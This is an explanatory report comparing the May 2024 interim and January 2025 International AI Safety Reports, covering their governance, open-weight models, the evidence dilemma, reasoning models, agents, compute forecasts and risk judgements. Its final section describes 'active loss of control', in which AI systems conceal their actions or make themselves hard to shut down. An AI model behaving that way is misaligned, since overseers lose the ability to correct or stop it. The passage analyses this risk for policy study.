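# From the 2024 interim report to the January 2025 International AI Safety Report

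## The interim report of May 2024 and what it left undone

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the science on what advanced AI can do, what harm it could cause and which technical methods might limit that harm. The UK government commissioned it with the backing of some thirty countries. It is written by independent experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera et al., 2024), appeared in May 2024. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Two shorter Key Updates followed in October and November 2025, and the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), was published in February 2026.

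### The Bletchley Park mandate

The project grew out of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day the countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration, pledging to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of "frontier AI", the summit's name for the most capable general models. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants saw a "fragmented and incomplete understanding of frontier AI" as a key challenge, and they differed over which risks should come first. On the second day they agreed to support a "State of the Science" report.

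The UK's science department commissioned Bengio to chair the report. In *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK government promised a summary of the best existing research, with no new material and no policy or regulatory recommendations. It also promised to provide the secretariat, the office that organises the work. The AI Safety Institute, a British public body that tests advanced models, hosted this office, whose members included one from Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec. The arrangement was meant to be temporary, but the UK government (2025) later agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home.

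Formally, the writers had almost complete independence. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the Chair the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Participating countries nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice, comments on drafts and sees a near-final version. If the panel cannot agree, the Chair decides, and members who still object may have their views printed in footnotes or an appendix.

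The British government was still closely involved in the work. Its secretariat advised Bengio on whom to recruit, collated the panel's comments, coordinated the edits that followed and advised on making the text suitable for a policy audience. The Crown owns the copyright. None of this gave ministers a veto, and Bengio wrote in his foreword that the government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". The safeguard for that independence was Bengio's final say as Chair, since the project had no institutional home outside the sponsoring government.

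### Where the comparison with the climate panel fails

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said at the summit that the idea for the project was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). The two are alike in their basic task, since both groups of scientists summarise published research and leave the choice of policy to governments.

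The comparison with the IPCC fails at the last stage, government approval. IPCC member governments go through each report's Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the scientists in the room, until they agree on the text. They then "accept" the underlying report as a whole, without debating each line (IPCC, 2024). Bengio's report went through neither procedure. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations named people who could comment on it, but governments didn't have to endorse any of the text and, under the published rules, couldn't block any of it.

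*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) compares the strengths and weaknesses of the two models. Line-by-line approval by 195 governments helps bring the IPCC's findings into national and international policy, but the process usually takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. The interim report took only six months, but governments did not negotiate its wording and so have less of a stake in its findings. The paper therefore recommends two parallel processes, a slow, broad UN assessment that member states help to write and a quick annual one, led by scientists, on advanced AI alone. Something like that division has since come about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writers kept full discretion over the text, presents itself as a complement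 to the UN's scientific panel on AI.

### What the interim report covered

Discussion at Bletchley Park had been about frontier AI, but the interim report used the term general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. It distinguished a model, the trained mathematical core (such as GPT-4), from a system, the product built around it (such as the ChatGPT app). The tasks may all lie within a single field, so AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecules, counts as general-purpose AI, but a program that only plays chess does not. The term is also distinct from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match or surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks.

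Throughout the series, "compute" means the computing resources used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, the elementary steps of arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues reported that training notable models took about 10<sup>15</sup> operations in 2010. Inflection-2, the largest model of 2023 with a published figure, took 10<sup>25</sup>, ten billion times as many. "Scaling" means improving models by training them with more compute and more data. In the years before the interim report, the compute used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year and their training datasets grew 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 to 3 each year.

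Seventy-five experts contributed. Bengio, in a blog post titled *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, counted 32 nominees on the panel and 26 senior advisers, and a writing group of 16 did most of the drafting. They sorted the risks into three classes:

- Malicious use covers scams and fake sexual images, disinformation, hacking, and help with biological or other weapons.
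- Malfunctions are harms that nobody intends. The writers put unreliable products and biased decisions here, along with loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.
- Systemic risks come from wide adoption: lost jobs, a growing gap between countries that build AI and those that do not, dependence on a few companies, environmental damage, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement.

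The interim report's classes of risk include both well-documented and conjectural harms. Scams and bias were already happening, but the report found no strong evidence that the models of early 2024 posed a danger of sophisticated hacking, biological weapons or loss of control. It treated some conditions separately because they make several risks worse at once, including commercial pressure to release products quickly and developers' poor understanding of how their own models work.

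The interim report left out narrow AI and military uses such as autonomous weapons. It did not try to assess AI's benefits in full, and it gave no detailed account of the arguments for and against releasing a model's parameters to the public. It discussed technical methods but no policy interventions, which was stricter than its published principles required. Those principles required neutrality and forbade recommendations, but they would still have allowed a neutral description of what various governments were doing.

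### The verdict: no agreement on pace, no strong assurance

The experts could not agree on how fast general-purpose AI would improve. Some expected slow progress, some rapid and some extremely rapid, and the interim report endorses none of these views. They disagreed mainly about whether more scaling and the refinement of known techniques would be enough for further large gains, or whether those gains would require new ideas.

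Those who trusted scaling could point out that as developers add compute and data, a language model's errors in predicting the next word fall along a smooth curve, which researchers can fit and extend. Scores on broad tests had also risen. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4 first scored 42.5%, and researchers later raised that to 84.3%, close to the score of expert humans, by using better methods with the same model. Sceptics answered that such tests overstate the models' abilities, because models sometimes memorise patterns or have seen the answers in training. They held that current systems lack causal reasoning, common sense and the ability to form abstractions from little data, and that scaling would not provide these. If a breakthrough was necessary, it could take many years.

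The smooth curves do not settle the dispute, because they describe past measurements and there is no mathematical guarantee that they hold beyond the range researchers have tested. They are also much better for predicting a model's average error than for predicting when a particular skill will appear. Some researchers had seen abilities such as adding large numbers emerge abruptly once models reached a certain size. Others found that part of this abruptness disappears when success is measured more gradually. It remained unclear how early anyone could foresee a dangerous ability.

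The interim report was more definite about inputs. It projected that, if trends continued, some models would by the end of 2026 be trained with 40 to 100 times as much compute as the largest models of 2023, using methods 3 to 20 times as efficient. (Fourfold annual growth for three years gives a factor of 64, within the first range.) Multiplying the two ranges gives an effective increase of 120 to 2,000 times, so the size of the increase was very uncertain even if the trends continued. Shortages of text, chips, money or electricity could also interrupt them.

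The experts agreed that no known method gave strong assurance against harm from general-purpose AI. Developers tested models by trying many inputs, but these spot checks could miss hazards because a model might behave differently with other users or after small modifications. Outside auditors often lacked the access they needed for a rigorous check. Developers could train a model to resist inputs designed to make it misbehave, but attackers could usually find new ones with low to moderate effort. Methods for explaining a model's outputs from its inner workings were still at an early stage.

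### The requests for the next edition

Bengio closed the interim report with a Chair's note conceding that the short schedule had left "many important issues unaddressed or only covered briefly". A page headed "Differing views" follows, with comments from only one of the 32 panel members, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee. He found the general tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report states that the future of AI is not predetermined, but thought its language could still suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice.

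Other panel members disagreed about the tone. In the UK government's press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the Spanish and Israeli nominees both praised the text as balanced. But a launch press release is unlikely to include criticism. Seoighe's was the only dissent noted in the report, which shows only that no one else used the option to have one noted. The report was gloomy partly because governments had asked the experts to catalogue risks. A report that does this and leaves out most of the benefits will be gloomy even if every sentence in it is fair. Pouget and colleagues listed this focus on risk among the project's limitations, because many countries care at least as much about the benefits. They also noted that most of the countries involved were rich and that the writers had no way to receive confidential company data or public comments.

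The Chair's note and a second entry by Seoighe contain the requests that the next edition inherited. Bengio asked for:

- a larger body of scientific literature, and a better synthesis of it into short, precise assessments;
- clearer judgements of how convincing individual studies are, given their methods. The interim passage on water shows the need: the writers cited a prediction that AI could consume billions of cubic metres by 2027 and added that researchers still dispute how to measure such use, without telling the reader how far to trust the figure;
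- more on the global AI divide, the unequal access to AI and its benefits. The interim writers had traced it to the cost of chips, shortages of skilled people and unreliable electricity in poorer regions;
- more on the environment. The interim writers had estimated that the largest training runs of 2023 used about 40 gigawatt-hours each, and that a tripling every year would bring a single run to 90 terawatt-hours by 2030, over half of what all US data centres used in 2022;
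- a sharper line between the kinds of AI in and out of scope. The interim definition took in AlphaFold 3 but set the focus on AI "at least as capable" as chatbot models such as GPT-4 Turbo, and it is hard to see how anyone would compare the two;
- evidence from companies and from more civil society groups. Bengio had kept out private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, although companies had driven most of the recent advances and had published research that the writers cited. The exclusion was not watertight either, since Japan's nominee to the panel came from Sony.

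Seoighe asked for:

- an assessment of what generative AI does to the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, with attention to social as well as technical causes;
- an account of the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce societal risks, alongside the technical methods;
- a discussion of human rights assessments that developers would carry out before they build and deploy a system. He called the lack of one a "significant omission".

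## How the report was rewritten between May 2024 and January 2025

The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), appeared eight months after the interim report and is about two and a half times as long. Its conclusion begins on page 214, compared with page 83 in the interim report. Bengio recruited more writers for the full edition and, for the first time, let companies comment on a draft.

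### Contributors and reviewers

The number of contributors rose from 75 to 96. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, nominated a member to the Expert Advisory Panel, bringing it to 33 members. All sixteen interim writers stayed and thirteen more joined, including Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies the energy use of AI. The group of senior advisers grew from 26 to 32, and its new members included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Countries and international bodies nominated only the 33 panel members, although Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes all 96 contributors as their nominees.

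The interim report thanked five organisations for comments, all based in Britain, including the government's AI Safety Institute. The *International AI Safety Report* names 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies as reviewers. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI is not on the list, although many of the report's examples involve its models.

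One reviewer, the technology association AI Forum New Zealand, wrote that it was one of 80 organisations invited to contribute. Because the material was confidential, it set up a small committee to respond. The committee asked for more on the risks to Māori and other indigenous peoples, on support for languages with little digital text, and on the governance of data. The published report calls for native speakers and language activists to help build tests in such languages, but it is unclear whether the committee's comments prompted that passage. The committee included staff from a telecoms company and an engineering firm, so "civil society" and "industry" reviewers were not clearly separate.

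The independent experts kept the final say over the content. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page on which it released the text, states that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content, but also that Bengio and the writers considered all feedback and included it "where needed". Any feedback they included did influence the content, so the first statement probably means that no reviewer had a vote. The report lists its reviewers but not what each of them asked for, so readers cannot check how far Meta's or Anthropic's comments changed the text.

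The report's chapters draw on evidence published before 5 December 2024. The rules provided for publication by the end of that year, but the launch slipped to late January. In the eight weeks between the cutoff and the launch, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio discussed them in an opening note, and daggers beside several key findings refer the reader to it.

### A structure built around managing risk

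The interim report treated the testing of AI as a separate subject and discussed it before the risks. The January 2025 report moved it after the risks, into a new part on risk management, where testing is one stage in a sequence. An organisation first identifies a risk and assesses its size. It then decides whether the risk is tolerable, takes measures to reduce it, and assigns responsibility for the whole process. A table lists about 25 methods for these stages, many of them borrowed from older industries. One is the safety case, already used in aerospace and railways, in which a developer must argue from evidence that its product is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

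AI risk assessment also lags far behind the fields from which the report borrowed its methods. Some nuclear regulators require operators to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a fixed limit. Nobody can yet produce comparable numbers for general-purpose AI, and the report acknowledges that most of the methods in its table have not yet been validated for it.

The "cross-cutting risk factors" of May 2024 became "general challenges for risk management and policymaking", six of them technical and four societal. Much of the content was familiar, but the January 2025 report focused on why these conditions make harm hard to prevent. Competition is one example. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated 40 million dollars, while a single answer from it costs a few cents, so whoever leads can serve a huge market cheaply. A developer that skips safety tests to get ahead may therefore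 win most of the customers. The report acknowledged that this argument relies on economic theory and evidence from other industries, such as early commercial aviation, because nobody had directly studied safety spending in the AI market.

Chapters on particular risks now also cover what is new since May 2024, the main gaps in the evidence and the challenges for policymakers. The privacy chapter notes that people increasingly use AI in healthcare and at work, and that evidence is lacking on how much of its training data a model memorises and might reveal. Policymakers may struggle to see the scale of the problem because a leak may do no noticeable harm for a long time. This format brings the report closer to advice than its promise of neutrality suggests. The statement that policymakers "need robust analyses" of some question, for example, is a recommendation, even if only for more research.

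### Open-weight models and marginal risk

The chapter on open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, is the only chapter on risks that had no counterpart in the interim report. An open-source model also comes with a licence that lets anybody use, study, change and share it, though experts disagree about whether its developer must publish the code and training data too. The *International AI Safety Report* sets out a seven-step scale of openness. It runs from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chatbots, paid programming interfaces and downloadable models such as Meta's Llama 3, to models such as GPT-NeoX, whose weights, code and data are all free of restrictions.

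The case for releasing model weights starts with the cost of training. The computing power to train Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million, and the report cited a projection that the most expensive training run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Few universities, small firms or governments can afford that much, but if they can download a model's weights, they can adapt it to a minority language or to medical notes, for example. Outside researchers can also examine such a model more deeply than one they can use only through a chat window, and find more of its flaws.

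The main argument against releasing a model's weights is the risk of misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who hold the weights can remove that training or train the model further for a harmful purpose. Flaws also spread, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Nobody can recall a model after release, and one as large as Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, fits on a USB stick.

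Free weights could increase or reduce competition. They help small firms build products, but they can also make a large company's model the industry standard. That company can then adopt outsiders' improvements for free.

To weigh these arguments, the International AI Safety Report used marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds or removes compared with what people can already use, such as closed models or a search engine. It reported that a "high-level consensus" in favour of this standard had formed since May 2024. The marginal risk was small for biological weapons in early studies, because people with internet access but no AI model found relevant information about as often as people who also had a 2023 chatbot. Fake sexual images carried a large marginal risk, as several studies found that such images, including images of children, increased significantly because developers had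 openly released image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

The marginal risk standard can mislead if regulators compare each new model only with the one before it. If each of ten successive releases raised some risk by 7 per cent, every increase might look tolerable, but together they would almost double the risk. The International AI Safety Report called this a "boiling frog" scenario. To avoid it, according to the report, companies or regulators must first set a total level of risk that they are willing to accept. The report also acknowledged that most current research does not measure the marginal risk of open models. A regulator who adopted the standard in January 2025 would therefore often have had to wait for figures or act without them.

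### The evidence dilemma

The January writers gave this choice a name, the "evidence dilemma", and made it one of their key findings. The argument has four steps:

1. AI abilities sometimes improve in leaps, and the risks can then arrive in leaps too. Students' use of AI to cheat went from negligible to widespread within a year.
2. The faster a risk arrives, the harder it is to manage by reacting to it, and the more valuable preparation becomes.
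3. While the evidence is incomplete, however, nobody can be sure that the risk will arrive, or that it has not arrived already.
4. Early measures may therefore turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. Waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or may even make it impossible to limit the harm.

The International AI Safety Report presents commitments that companies and governments make in advance as a partial way out of the dilemma. Some commitments trigger safeguards once tests reveal a particular danger. One company, for instance, has promised extra layers of defence as soon as a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Other schemes require a developer to supply evidence of safety before it releases a model. When the evidence is thin, a developer may go ahead under the first approach but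 must wait under the second. The report describes both without choosing between them, and to that extent its presentation of the dilemma is neutral.

Their account of the risks of acting too early or too late is less even-handed. In it, acting too early wastes effort, while acting too late may cause irreversible harm, so a reader who accepts it will lean towards acting early. It omits the benefits that a needless rule might block. The example of cheating illustrates only the danger of waiting, although the studies of chatbots and biological weapons could have illustrated the danger of a premature alarm. Schools could also respond to cheating after it had spread, so the example shows how quickly a risk can arrive but does little to illustrate irreversible harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* corrected part of the imbalance by acknowledging that acting on limited evidence might produce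 "ineffective or even harmful policies".

The phrase soon entered policy work. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an AI safety bill, appealing to "empirical evidence and science". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the dilemma at length and uses the January text as a guide to where experts agree and disagree.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on an effective altruism forum, also criticizes the passage, treating it as an example of the claim that policy can do without evidence. This is a misreading, since the passage contrasts limited evidence with stronger evidence, and officials often act on limited evidence. The post makes a better objection that the dilemma does not specify how much evidence is enough. If a weak study can justify a rule, someone could find a study to support a rule based on almost any fear.

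The report's own contributors disagreed on that question. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argued that governments should demand a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that are hard to reverse or require a heavy commitment. Seven of the seventeen, including Bommasani, worked on the January edition as writers or senior advisers. A statement published by Stanford RegLab, a research group on law and regulation, similarly warns that major legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers do not clearly understand the risks.

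Stephen Casper, another of the report's writers, took a different view within weeks of its launch. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is also a good reason to introduce process rules at once, because a duty to register large models or report incidents produces the missing evidence. Research alone will not fill the gap, since companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to measure. They add that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

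This distinction makes the dilemma much less serious. If a feared risk never appears, a duty to register models will only have given some companies a little extra paperwork, so acting early does little harm. Casper and colleagues call that burden practically negligible. They are probably right about registration, but some of their fifteen proposals, such as risk assessments by independent outsiders, would be more burdensome. The two camps also disagree less than they seem to, because the RegLab statement includes a call for more transparency about how companies design and develop AI. By Casper and colleagues' count, in February 2025 the UK met only one of the fifteen proposals, by having a national AI institute, and the EU at least partly met fourteen.

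### What became of the May 2024 requests

Bengio's closing note to the interim report contained six requests for the next edition, and the Irish panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, had added three.

| Request | Outcome | What the January edition contains |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio: more literature, better synthesis | Met | References numbered past 1,360, up from about 860; stated evidence gaps |
| Bengio: clearer judgements of individual studies | Partly met | Gaps described for whole fields, while single figures, such as a return of €65–95 billion on European open-source software, still appear without comment on the method |
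| Bengio: the global AI divide | Partly met | About four pages instead of one, but with a narrower subject |
| Bengio: the environment | Met | About eleven pages instead of one |
| Bengio: a sharper line around the AI in scope | Partly met | A rule for models that developers adapt to narrow tasks, but AlphaFold 3 still stands beside GPT-4o as an example of the most advanced AI |
| Bengio: evidence from companies and civil society | Met | Comments from 33 organisations |
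| Seoighe: effects on information, education and democracy | Partly met | A chapter on the manipulation of public opinion, as in May 2024, and none on education |
| Seoighe: the range of regulatory approaches | Dropped | Scattered mentions of laws such as the EU's AI Act, without a comparison |
| Seoighe: human rights assessments | Partly met | A few brief mentions among the methods of risk management, without an account of how to carry one out |

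The chapter on the AI divide grew longer but covered a narrower subject. Bengio had asked about access to AI's benefits, but the chapter, now titled "Global AI R&D divide", concerns the concentration of research and development in a few Western countries and China. The January report went further than the May report on the environment. It found no clear sign that growth in AI's use of energy, water and raw materials was slowing, despite more efficient technology, and added that researchers know too little about how much compute a given ability requires to set energy limits for particular uses.

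The International AI Safety Report still left AI's benefits out of scope, but it now called them "vast" and stated that most applications of AI help people and organisations to be more effective. The tone changed mainly in the foreword and at the end of the key findings. In the joint foreword, the British and French ministers called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". The key findings end by warning that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and reminding readers that people's choices will decide its future. This seems to answer Seoighe's complaint about the tone, though this is an inference, and the interim report had already made the same point about choices. The conclusions of both reports name mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control as the worst outcomes.

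In May 2024, three months before Pouget and colleagues' paper came out, Bengio had already promised to seek evidence from companies. Their paper therefore probably didn't prompt the opening to companies, although Claire Dennis, one of its two lead authors, appears in the January list of the secretariat. The January edition also describes no channel for confidential data or public comments, two gaps that Pouget and colleagues had pointed out.

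The page headed "Differing views" disappeared. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) confirms that panel members could still have their dissent noted. Seoighe was still on the panel, so he may have been satisfied with the new text, or he may have let the matter rest.

The January conclusion also dropped the interim conclusion's appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* had derived from this principle "an urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into the risks, and the January conclusion still includes that need. The omission suits a report with a stated commitment to neutrality, because the precautionary principle is a rule for choosing policies and would settle the evidence dilemma in favour of early action.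 Casper and colleagues note that Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to both editions, had argued against the principle in *AI Snake Oil*, but any link between their objections and the deletion is conjecture.

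## New evidence on reasoning models, agents and risk

In September 2024, between the two editions, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, which is a model trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. Much of the new evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* came from tests of o1, and the evidence changed the judgements of some risks much more than others.

### How a reasoning model works

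Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text, which gives it general knowledge. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. o1 generated many of its own examples in the form of "chains of thought", the written steps between a question and an answer, and learned from which chains succeeded and which failed. When given a new problem, o1 breaks it into parts, tries an approach and can switch to another before giving its final answer.

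This kind of training needs a way to tell success from failure. Most successes with machine-generated training data had come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a program. The January report described it as unclear whether the method would work in fields such as medical research, where checking one answer can take months of experiments.

The interim report had already mentioned that prompting a model to "think step-by-step" could improve its answers, and that developers could use software to choose the best of several answers. OpenAI trained o1 to work through such steps, and researchers began to measure how much a model gained from extra computation.

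Inference is the running of a trained model, and inference scaling means letting the model use more compute on each problem. The model can write a longer chain of thought, or it can produce many answers from which software picks the most common or the most highly rated. Two studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report* found that ability rises roughly with the logarithm of the compute spent per problem. As a formula:

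S ≈ a + b log<sub>10</sub> C

Here S is the test score, C is the compute spent on each problem, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. Every tenfold increase in compute adds b points to the score. If b were 10, a model that scored 50% would need ten times the compute to reach 60%, a hundred times to reach 70% and a thousand times to reach 80%. The rule holds only over a limited range, since no score can pass 100%. Within that range, a developer can get better answers from an existing model by spending more compute on each problem.

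Returns on training compute follow a similar curve, but a developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody asks a question. Reasoning models are therefore expensive to use, although prices for a given level of ability were falling fast. A million words from GPT-3 cost about $25 in 2022. A year later, the same amount from Llama 2 7B, which performed equally well, cost about $1.

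GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, shows how much o1 improved on earlier models. People without doctoral-level knowledge of the field could not answer these questions correctly even with access to the internet. GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023 and GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024. In September 2024 o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 70%, which matched the score of people with a PhD in the relevant field.

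Guessing inflates all three scores. Each question has four options, so a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. Solving for k gives about 11% for GPT-4, 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o1-preview. By this estimate, the share of known answers rose by 21 percentage points in eleven months and then by 28 in four. The comparison does not isolate the effect of inference scaling, because o1-preview differed from GPT-4o in its training as well as in the compute it used per question. The International AI Safety Report attributes only part of the rise to the long chain of thought.

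Reasoning models still made mistakes that people would not. When researchers inserted obviously irrelevant sentences into primary-school arithmetic problems, o1-preview's accuracy fell by 17.5%. Long problems were another weakness. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, should complete ten steps about 60% of the time, but two studies of various models found that errors mounted faster than this kind of calculation predicts. Some researchers concluded that these systems do not really reason, but experts were divided.

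### Agents and the time limit

An AI agent is a general-purpose AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little or no human oversight. Developers usually build one by surrounding a model with "scaffolding", software that lets it divide a goal into smaller tasks, browse websites and run code. The May 2024 interim report found that agents could do many simple tasks but were unreliable at complex ones, especially those with many steps.

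The January 2025 report had firmer measurements. One evaluation used 77 tasks, from exploiting basic website flaws to training machine-learning models. With scaffolding, leading models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed nearly 40% of them, about as many as people who had 30 minutes for each task. The evaluators also set seven harder tasks that resembled AI research, and o1 made some progress on two but finished neither. On a high-quality subset of SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, the best agent's success rate rose from 22% in April 2024 to 45% in August.

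Wijk and colleagues compared agents with expert engineers on open-ended problems in AI research engineering, giving both different amounts of time. The agents did better with two hours or less, and the engineers did better with eight hours or more. A passage in the *International AI Safety Report* loosely describes this as an advantage for agents on tasks shorter than eight hours, but the study varied the time allowed. The result suggests that agents made useful progress quickly and that people gained more from the extra hours. This fits the January report's finding that most experts thought AI could not yet carry out a programming or research project lasting several days.

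The study also mattered for forecasts. Engineering takes up the largest share of the time spent on AI research, so AI may improve faster if agents take over some of this work. The January report said that developers already used AI widely to write code, select training data and help design chips, but that researchers had hardly studied how this affected the pace of progress.

### The compute forecasts and their outcome

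The May 2024 interim report forecast that the largest training runs at the end of 2026 would be 40 to 100 times the size of the largest in 2023. The January 2025 report projected roughly 100 times by then and 10,000 times by 2030. It also projected faster algorithmic progress, with training becoming three times as efficient each year, or about 27 times as efficient by the end of 2026, compared with 3 to 20 times in the interim report. Multiplying the two January figures for 2026 gives an effective increase of about 2,700 times, which is above the top of the range implied by the interim report.

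The January figures for 2030 were based on new research into four possible obstacles: electricity, chips, data and the speed at which chips can exchange information. The study found that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be technically feasible by then. It could not show whether companies would find such a run worth its cost.

Public data do not show that the hundredfold increase has happened. In a summary from mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's computing needs, put the largest known training run at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The multiple depends on the baseline:

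| 2023 model used as baseline | Operations used in training | Grok 4 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 (published figure) | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | about 50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (estimate by Epoch AI) | 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | about 23 |

The first multiple is within the May range, and the second is below it. GPT-4 Turbo is the better baseline, because the forecasts concerned the largest models of 2023 and Inflection-2 was only the largest with a published figure. A hundredfold increase on GPT-4 Turbo would need 2.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, more than four times Grok 4's total. The record had also hardly risen since February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These comparisons include only known runs. Epoch AI could not estimate o1's training compute, for example, and a company may have completed a larger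 run without disclosing its size.

A lack of hardware does not seem to explain the shortfall. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that number per month and expected it to more than double by the end of 2026. At 40 a month, the site could complete a single run 100 times the size of GPT-4's in two and a half months.

Companies used much of their compute for experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, probably because market pressure discouraged it from taking the time to train more. OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5 was still likely higher, because it used more for experiments. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, similarly reports that leading companies use large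 amounts of compute to find the best training methods before committing to a long run. It adds that Grok 4, despite its record amount of training data, did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report anticipated part of this, warning that inference scaling and the use of models to generate training data could push total compute above the figures for training alone. The largest training run being smaller than expected is therefore weak evidence of slow progress.

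### Hacking, biological weapons and loss of control

The two editions reached the following judgements on the three most disputed risks.

| Risk | Interim report, May 2024 | January 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated tasks | Significant progress in finding and exploiting flaws; a growing but still limited risk |
| Biological weapons | No clear evidence that AI helped malicious users more than the internet did | More evidence of risk; real-world effect still unclear |
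| Loss of control | Negligible risk from existing AI; some experts saw a "low-likelihood" future risk | No meaningful risk from existing AI; some experts saw a "modest-likelihood" future risk |

The judgement on hacking changed most clearly. In May, the interim report described models that could break into a highly insecure website but identified none that could manage a multi-stage attack. The strongest new evidence came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by two US government research agencies in which teams build AI systems to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. In a test based on the competition, GPT-4o detected 21% of the vulnerabilities and o1 detected 79%. Google had also used AI to discover a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, which was then repaired.

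Finding flaws in source code is easier than breaking into a working system, because an intruder usually knows little about the target and a single wrong character can ruin an attempt. Models improved less on tests closer to real intrusion. On one of these, Cybench, the best score rose from 10% to 17.5% between March and June 2024, and unaided models solved no task that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. Models might have seen some of the tests' code in training, which would inflate their scores, but the scores also left out near misses that a moderately skilled person could have turned into successes.

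Whether AI would help attackers or defenders more remained as uncertain in January as it had been in May. The International AI Safety Report now specified that attackers would benefit if AI automated attacks but not the matching defences, or if they obtained tools that some defenders lacked. Hospitals and small firms, for example, are often slow to adopt new defences, and old software can stay unrepaired for weeks after somebody finds a flaw.

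The new evidence on biological weapons came mainly from OpenAI's own tests of o1. Expert graders preferred o1's plans to those of human experts 72% of the time, and OpenAI raised its rating of the model's biological risk from low to medium. Nobody had published a test of whether novices could put such help to practical use. The graders' preference was a reason for concern, but they were comparing written plans, so the result did not measure how much more likely an attack had become.

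The May 2024 interim report defined loss of control as scenarios in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain advanced AI agents, even if it becomes clear that they are causing harm. The January 2025 report defined it as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The January definition is broader in that it covers systems other than agents and does not mention harm, but narrower in that it requires that nobody be in control. If a criminal group controlled an AI system that the rest of society could not restrain, the case would fit only the May definition.

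The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 also distinguished passive from active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, because they trust the systems or cannot keep up with them. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by concealing what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. A system would have to be able to do this and also use that ability, either because somebody had instructed it to or because its training had gone wrong.

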